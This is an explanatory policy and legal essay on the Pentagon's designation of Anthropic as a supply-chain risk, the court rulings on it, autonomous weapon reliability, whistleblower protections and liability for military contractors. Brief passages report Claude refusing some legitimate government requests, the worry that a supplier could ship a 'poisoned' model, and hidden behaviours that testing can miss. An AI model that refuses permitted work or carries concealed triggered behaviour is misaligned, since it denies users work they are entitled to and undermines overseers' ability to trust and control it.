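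On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' unrelated business.

OpenAI, a rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Companies that signed new contracts presumably accepted the "any lawful use" provision, since Hegseth had made it mandatory. OpenAI's agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published. It is unclear how much that layer restricts.

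#### Whether Anthropic could interfere

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the Pentagon's written case in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during an operation, and that the company's terms amounted to an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the military could call the company in real time to request an exception. A ship's crew with 33 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call.

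Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although regulations assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Michael's office is also one of the three that must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, so Michael, who wanted the restriction removed, would also help decide whether a weapon that used Claude was ready for that stage.

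The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, or see what users ask. Claude doesn't change by itself. Updating it means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon and its contractors test the replacement first. The government dropped its claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" replacement. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings the buyer can't inspect.

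But a supplier can influence a model without access to it, because training affects which requests the model will refuse. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem. On a weapon, a refusal would be a stop control that the buyer had not specified. Testers could look for such refusals by giving the model thousands of realistic requests. If it accepted 2,995 in a row, they could be 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than one in a thousand similar requests. Such testing could miss a hidden behavior that only a rare situation triggers, whichever supplier made the model.

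#### Two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, which led to two cases.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" |
| Did the law require hostile intent? | Yes | No |
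| Why the Pentagon acted | Substantially to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also found that the statute covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

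The appeals court considered a broader statute. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court also found it significant that Anthropic could in theory supply updates.

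Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In what may be the same episode, the California court found only that an Anthropic executive had "questioned" a use of Claude and that Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection. The dissenting D.C. Circuit judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

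On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Foretek (2026) reported on November 18 that the government had replied that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on November 20, and Morse (2026) thought the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

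Going into December, an injunction blocks one designation, but the other remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says contractors should treat the second as an active requirement. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits the company had insisted on in the negotiations, and he may have meant its standard terms.

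### Was the technical judgment sound?

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's judgment that it was not reliable enough was plausible. Neither side disputed that models like Claude can act against their developers' intentions, or that the danger grows when they work with little supervision. But Amodei gave no failure rates in his statement, so outsiders can't check how far short the model fell.

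A failure rate alone wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a model mistakes one civilian vessel in 500 for a hostile one. The boat would select a wrong target about twice every five days in a strait where it examines 200 civilian vessels a day, but about once in 250 days in open water where it examines two a day. Anthropic could judge its model better than it could judge the surroundings and interlocks of every weapon that might include the model.

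Amodei's judgment also applies only to the AI systems of February 2026, and a later model might do much better or fail in new ways. A supplier that bases a restriction on reliability should test each new model and say what results would lead it to lift the restriction. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance, however, would remain even if the technology worked perfectly.

### Should a supplier be able to enforce its judgment?

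Even if Anthropic was right about Claude, that doesn't mean a company should decide how an elected government fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a chief executive. A supplier may also restrict a product for commercial or political reasons and claim they are technical. Suppliers rarely know the details of an operation, and a term that seemed sensible in peacetime could lead to deaths in an unforeseen emergency. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The June memorandum's demand that AI systems respect the chain of command reflects the same concern.

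One argument for supplier limits is that the company may be the only party that both knows how its product fails and is in a position to refuse. An engineer inside the program can be overruled to meet a deadline, and her caveat can be left out of a summary. A contract term is much harder to overlook, because the government has to accept it, renegotiate it or go elsewhere. In each case the government stays in charge of its operations and loses only the ability to use one company's product for a purpose the company has openly declined to support.

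The "any lawful use" provision doesn't replace the technical check that a supplier's limit provides, because an unreliable weapon can still be lawful. If the department's own testing and senior review work well, a supplier's limit adds little to them. But the department can waive the review, and it has cut the staff of its independent test office.

The argument against supplier control is much stronger during an operation than before a purchase. If a company can halt a boat remotely because it disapproves of a mission, it holds a military power that nobody gave it. Stating its limits before the sale gives the government time to find an alternative. This distinction matters less when no other product is good enough, because the government must then accept the terms or go without the capability. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which made it easier for the Pentagon to stop buying from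 Anthropic but harder to justify punishing it.

A contract for the patrol boat could let the Navy decide how to use it while requiring officials to consider what the supplier knows. The supplier would give up any means of disabling the boat remotely and would have to enter the boat's known failures and test results in the hazard log. In return, it could record there that it considered the boat unfit for a particular use, and the official who accepted the risk would have to sign beneath that objection. The Navy could still use the boat that way, so the supplier would have to decide before signing the contract whether it could accept that.

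## Protection for those who object, and liability after an accident

Suppose the acquisition executive has accepted the jamming risk and the patrol boats are about to deploy. The tester who saw a boat ignore its halt command still thinks one of the boats will kill someone. She can drop the matter, take it outside her chain of command, or resign. If she takes it outside, American law forbids her superiors from punishing her, but it doesn't require anyone to fix the boat.

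### Three laws for three kinds of employee

Her protection depends on who employs her.

| | Service member | Civil servant | Contractor's employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | 10 U.S.C. § 1034 | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 | 10 U.S.C. § 4701 |
| Whom she can tell | Congress, an inspector general, her chain of command and some other officials | Almost anyone, including a journalist, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release | Congress, an inspector general, the GAO, Pentagon contract officials, the Justice Department, a court, or company managers who investigate misconduct |
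| Who handles a complaint of reprisal | An inspector general, then the service secretary | The Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board | The Pentagon's inspector general, then the department's leadership |
| Can she sue for damages? | No | Not directly; she can appeal the board's decision to a court | Yes, if the department refuses relief or takes too long |

The U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section bars a company from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for a protected disclosure. Subcontractors' employees gained similar protection in July 2013, according to *‘Whistleblower Law’ Gains Momentum* (2014), an article from the military's media service, DVIDS. This law would not protect a BlackSea engineer who took unclassified test results to a newspaper, but a Navy civilian who did the same could be protected.

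The military statute also bans *restriction*, which means stopping a service member from lawfully communicating with Congress or an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Military Whistleblowers* lists four questions an investigator must answer in a reprisal case. Did the member make a protected communication, or did someone think she had? Did someone take or threaten an unfavorable action against her, or withhold a favorable one? Did the responsible official know about the communication? Would the official have done the same thing without it? Reprisal is established only if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. The last question is often the hardest, because a manager who moves a tester to another project can usually find an ordinary reason for it.

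### When a doubt counts as a danger

Engineers' objections don't always fit these laws. All three cover violations of law, gross mismanagement and, in the words of *10 USC 2409*, an older version of the contractor statute, "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A tester who reports that the halt command fails 40% of the time under jamming, and that a runaway boat could kill someone, has described a fairly specific danger, but an engineer who reports that nobody has verified the software may not have. The British testers who called the Chinook Mk 2's risk unquantifiable would have had trouble meeting this standard, even though they were concerned mainly because they didn't know the risk.

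Risk acceptance can also weaken the tester's protection. The Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't generally protect a civil servant who merely disagrees with a lawful policy decision, and an executive who signs for a High risk with the fleet's concurrence has made a lawful decision. The tester is therefore safer reporting the danger and the evidence for it, not only her view that the executive was wrong to accept the risk. If the program skipped the signature or left the jamming results out of the hazard log, she can also report a broken rule, which is easier to establish.

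#### What classification takes away

The figure that makes her warning specific may be classified, because an enemy could use it to learn what kind of jamming defeats the boat. She can take it to an inspector general or to a member of Congress's staff through an authorized channel, if the recipient has the right clearance. If she gives it to a journalist, she loses the Act's protection and may be committing a crime. The new portfolio manager for unmanned systems can decide what information about those programs is classified, so an official with an interest in the boats may influence how many people she can lawfully tell.

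An agency can also punish an engineer who objects by revoking her security clearance. She can't do her job without one, and since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, courts and the Merit Systems Protection Board have generally declined to review whether an agency was right to revoke a clearance. Other rules forbid using clearance decisions for reprisal, and inspectors general investigate complaints. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) substantiated a complaint that a Navy official at a cyberwarfare unit had recommended revoking someone's access to classified information in reprisal.

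### How many complaints succeed

The Pentagon's inspector general substantiates few reprisal cases. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers April through September 2025, when the office closed nine reprisal investigations and substantiated one, against the manufacturer Honeywell. It also closed four restriction investigations and substantiated two. In one of the substantiated cases, an Air Force colonel had discouraged an Army major from communicating with Congress, partly by being dismissive of the major's concerns.

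These figures count investigations, and many more people complain. The office's hotline took 22,341 contacts in a year and referred 9,609 cases for action, according to a fact sheet from what is now called the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026). Reprisal and restriction made up 15% of the allegations, which would be about 1,400 a year if each case contained one allegation. The two sets of figures can't be combined into a success rate, because the armed services' own inspectors general handle many of the cases and the hotline figure counts unscreened allegations.

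One success in nine is also too small a sample to pin down the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%. A low rate could mean that most complaints are unfounded, or that reprisal is hard to prove. Complainants can also settle without a finding, and the fact sheet lists 54 reprisal settlements. A tester who wants her job back may prefer a settlement, though it leaves no public finding that anyone punished her.

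The number of complaints partly reflects how many people know where to complain. DVIDS reported that the Pentagon's whistleblower ombudsman received four to six contacts a month in August 2013, and 270 in roughly the first half of 2014, after a campaign to inform staff of their rights. Reprisals probably didn't increase nearly as fast.

Protection for those who object also depends on investigators' capacity. Cabinet departments' inspectors general had on average 19% fewer staff in May 2026 than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). By one rough measure, the Pentagon inspector general's output has been fairly steady, with 16 investigations of reprisal, restriction and senior officials' misconduct completed in the half-year to September 2025 and 15 in the next, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report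 to the Congress* (2026).

None of the three laws requires the inspector general to decide whether the boats are safe. The tester could win her reprisal case and get her old job back even if the boats stay at sea with the same radio.

### Resigning in public

In 1985 David Parnas, a Canadian software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, joined a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to defend against Soviet nuclear missiles. The panel paid $1,000 a day. He resigned in June, after its first meeting, and published his reasons that fall as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

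Parnas began with the difference between software and most other engineered things. A bridge that holds twenty tons will almost certainly hold fifteen, but a program that works for inputs of ten and twenty may crash at fifteen, so engineers learn much less about it by testing a few points. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible states, far too many to test. He argued that, in practice, large programs become dependable because people use them, find the faults and fix them.

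SDI's software could not have gone through that process. Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test it, and its first real use would probably be its only one. The battle might last less than 90 minutes, which left no time for repairs. The designers would also have to anticipate weapons and decoys that the enemy could change without their knowledge. Parnas doubted that better programming methods, mathematical proof of programs or artificial intelligence would solve these problems. He concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the software, though he did not claim it was certain to fail.

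The panel continued without him. In December it agreed that the program's existing plans were poor but thought the software feasible if designers divided the defense among many battle stations that needed little coordination. Engineers could then test one station at a time, and a fault in one would not necessarily spread to the others. Parnas replied that the stations would have to share data to track thousands of objects and tell warheads from decoys, so engineers would learn little about how the stations worked together by testing them separately.

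Other defenders of the program pointed to the telephone network, a vast system that ran reliably on software. But the network's faults could surface over years of daily use, and nobody was trying to destroy it all at once.

Parnas's critics had a stronger argument when they said the defense needn't be perfect. Even an imperfect one could deter an attack by making the attacker unsure of success. Parnas answered that the program had promised to make nuclear weapons obsolete. If a defense stopped 90% of 5,000 warheads, 500 would still arrive, and no president could give up American missiles on that basis. Both points seem right, so Parnas had a strong case against the shield Reagan described but a weaker one against a limited defense meant to complicate an attack.

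In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that the system had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in war. The government dropped the original plan a few years later without building it, so nobody learned who was right. Patriot's record in 2003 gives each side a little evidence, since Patriot stopped the missiles but also shot down friendly aircraft.

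Parnas was in a good position to resign because he had a university post and could publish his whole argument, which drew on general knowledge of software. The patrol boat's tester might need the salary, and if her evidence is classified, she must keep it secret even after she leaves. She would also lose access to new results, and the program might replace her with someone less willing to object. Resigning works best for an expert whose argument outsiders can check, but even that expert loses a say in the official findings, as Parnas did when the members who stayed on his panel wrote its final report.

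### When the supplier is protected

If the boat kills someone, the victim's family is likely to sue the supplier. The supplier's main protection is *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. A Marine helicopter had crashed at sea during training, and the pilot drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, because water pressure could hold an outward-opening hatch shut. But the government's contract required a hatch that opened outward.

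The Court held that a military supplier isn't liable under state law for a design defect if it can show three things:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers in using the equipment that it knew of and the government did not.

The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States over its employees' negligence, but the government remains immune from some claims, including those over decisions that involve policy discretion, such as choosing a helicopter design. The Court reasoned that if families could sue the manufacturer over that choice, suppliers would raise their prices to cover the cost, and the government would end up paying for decisions that Congress had meant to exempt.

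The table applies the test to the patrol boat, on the assumption that its stop signal and video feed share an antenna and that jamming blocks both.

| What happened | Does the defense probably apply? |
|---|---|
| The Navy studied and approved drawings that showed the shared antenna, and the supplier reported its tests under jamming | Yes |
| The Navy approved the drawings, but the supplier kept the test results to itself | No, because it did not warn |
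| The contract asked only for an override "at all times", and the supplier chose the antenna | No, because the Navy did not specify that feature |
| The supplier used a cheaper relay than the drawings required, and it welded shut | No, because the boat did not conform |
| The Navy approved the drawings, and the supplier never tested the boat under jamming | Probably yes, because it had no knowledge to share |

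The vague requirement is therefore bad for the supplier too. A supplier that accepts "override the system at all times" loses most of its protection if the stop fails, though it may feel it has gained freedom. The better requirement, with its limits of 2 and 12 seconds, gives both sides a definite standard. The defense is weaker for a boat that a company designed on its own and sold as a stock model.

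#### Who becomes responsible

Where the defense applies, it moves responsibility to the official who approved the specification. The supplier's warning goes on file, and if a boat later fails in the way the supplier described, the official can't say that nobody knew. An engineer at the company therefore has a good argument to make to her managers, that a candid memo about the antenna protects the company. In many other industries, lawyers worry that such a memo will help the other side in court.

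The official who accepts a known risk is responsible for that decision but has hardly any legal liability. Federal law generally protects government employees from personal lawsuits over their official acts, and accepting a known risk is the kind of discretionary decision that the Federal Tort Claims Act exempts from claims against the government. The official may face questions from Congress or lose a promotion, but nobody is likely to pay damages.

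The defense can also weaken a supplier's reason to fix the boat. In the earlier example, better radios for 100 boats would prevent about 0.74 mishaps. If each mishap killed one person and cost the supplier $10 million in damages, the radios would save the supplier $7.4 million on average, so it would install them if they cost $5 million in total. With the defense, it can send a warning at almost no cost and wait for the Navy to pay for the radios. This is acceptable if the Navy reads the warning and makes a sensible choice, but the supplier has little financial interest in what the Navy chooses.

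The greater weakness, in the last row of the table, is that the test covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a company that suspects a problem has a reason not to look for it. The Navy can address this by writing a contract that requires tests under jamming. A supplier that skips the tests may then have failed to conform to the contract, and one that runs them has to report what it finds.

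#### Hencely v. Fluor

In April 2026 the Supreme Court refused to extend this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. The case concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, in which five people died. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which ran services at the base. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise him as its contract required. A wounded soldier sued Fluor, but a lower court dismissed the lawsuit on the ground that contractors working under military command in wartime were immune, even if they had disobeyed the military's instructions.

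The justices disagreed, 6 to 3. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what it is being sued for. If a contractor's operator disabled a patrol boat's safety lock against Navy instructions and the boat killed a sailor, the contractor could not escape a lawsuit merely because this happened in a war zone. It would have a much stronger defense if a naval officer had ordered the operator to disable the lock.

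Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that such trials would draw judges and juries into military decisions. Fluor had said it would try to blame the Army for letting the bomber onto the base. A boat's supplier could similarly argue that the real mistake was sending the boat into heavy jamming, and ask to question the commander about it. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) expected defense contractors to reconsider their risks and prices, and the Court had worried about this effect on costs in 1988.

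### When the injured person is a sailor

Under *Feres v. United States* (1950), a sailor hurt by the patrol boat while on duty can't sue the Navy. The case began after a soldier died in a barracks fire, and his widow said the Army had known the heating plant was unsafe. The Supreme Court held that the government is not liable under the tort claims law for injuries to service members that "arise out of or are in the course of activity incident to service."

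The law's text contains no such general exception, and critics, including some justices, say the Court invented it. The Court reasoned that service members already receive disability and death benefits without proving fault, and in later decisions it added that lawsuits would damage discipline by letting soldiers challenge their commanders' orders in court. Congress has since let service members file claims with the Pentagon over medical malpractice, but it has not changed the rest of the doctrine.

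*Feres* and *Boyle* can leave a dead sailor's family with nobody to sue. *Feres* bars a suit against the Navy, and *Boyle* protects the supplier if the Navy approved the shared antenna after a proper warning. In that case, the family would still receive benefits, including a $100,000 death gratuity, but no court would examine whether the boat should have sailed. If *Boyle* doesn't apply, the family can sue the supplier, and under a 1977 ruling the supplier can't recover what it pays them from the government.

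A civilian on a fishing boat has a better chance in court because *Feres* does not apply to her, and separate laws let her sue the United States over accidents involving its vessels. But courts generally exempt policy judgments from these suits too, and the Navy could argue that accepting the jamming risk was a policy judgment.

Neither doctrine prevents the Navy from disciplining the sailor who held the stop switch, so that sailor is the only person in the chain who is easy to punish and has no special defense.

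### Whether blame falls on the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish predicted roughly this outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. When the system fails, she argues, people tend to blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organization that built it. Her main examples are the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

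A civilian case fits her argument well. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and relied on the human driver to intervene. Federal investigators blamed the driver, who had been looking at her phone, but also Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, so the case shows uneven punishment more than false blame.

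In several military accidents, officials also blamed the operators at first. The Navy blamed the crew of the USS John S. McCain, the RAF blamed the Chinook's dead pilots, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the Patriot crew's tactical director. In each case, a later inquiry either criticized the equipment or found that the evidence didn't support blaming the operators.

Other accident reviews looked beyond the operators' actions. The Watchkeeper inquiries focused on the drone's landing logic, even though both crews had chosen the master override. The Navy blamed software for the runaway Fire Scout, and investigators of the JLENS balloon accident blamed design, procedures and people. After the 2025 harbor accident, the Navy mainly changed the equipment.

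The USS Vincennes case is harder to classify. In 1988 the cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed a fighter was descending toward them, but the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing. The Navy's investigation found that the system had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had misread the information. Elish would expect the investigation to attribute the error to the crew, but the Navy punished nobody. The investigating admiral recommended a letter of censure for one officer, and his superiors rejected the recommendation.

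Elish's argument is therefore more useful as a warning about early accounts and punishment than as a rule about what investigators conclude. A dozen well-known accidents can't show how often blame is misplaced, and Elish chose her own examples to illustrate an idea. Operators do sometimes cause accidents. Judging an operator fairly requires asking what she could have seen, how many seconds she had, and whether a trained colleague would have done better. A finding of "operator error" explains very little if the display showed a missile and she had five seconds to respond.

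The American services often run two investigations after a serious accident, and normally only one is made public. The safety investigation looks for causes and promises some witnesses confidentiality. A separate legal investigation produces the public report, which commanders can use for discipline. Outsiders mostly read the legal reports, where the question of fault is harder to avoid, so these reports may make the services look more willing to blame operators than their engineers are.

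### What incident reports could add

Accident investigations start after someone has been hurt or something expensive has been lost, but reports of near misses could reveal a faulty stop control earlier. Pooling these reports matters because each unit sees so few near misses. Suppose a software fault makes a boat ignore its halt command once in 500 attempts. A unit that sends 100 commands a year has only an 18% chance of seeing the fault that year, and may blame it on poor radio reception. Twenty such units together have a 91% chance of seeing it at least twice in a year, which is often enough for someone to notice a pattern.

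But the units have to report these failures, and if they report only a quarter of them, the chance of at least two reports falls to 26%. Sailors who expect a reprimand will report less often, especially if their own mistake contributed to the failure. Civil aviation addresses this with a confidential reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection excludes crimes and accidents. The Senate committee's proposed repository would probably need to offer similar protection if it is to collect much about operators' errors.

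Units should also record how many halt commands they send, including the ones that work. Without that number, a careful unit that reports six failures looks worse than a careless one that reports none.

A repository would change what officials and suppliers can claim after an accident. If the Air Force had recorded the same antenna fault on a drone, the Navy official who approved the boat would find it harder to say the danger was unknown. The supplier might argue that the government already knew and needed no warning. A court would then have to decide whether an entry in another service's database counts as the government's knowledge, so a careful supplier would still send its own warning letter.
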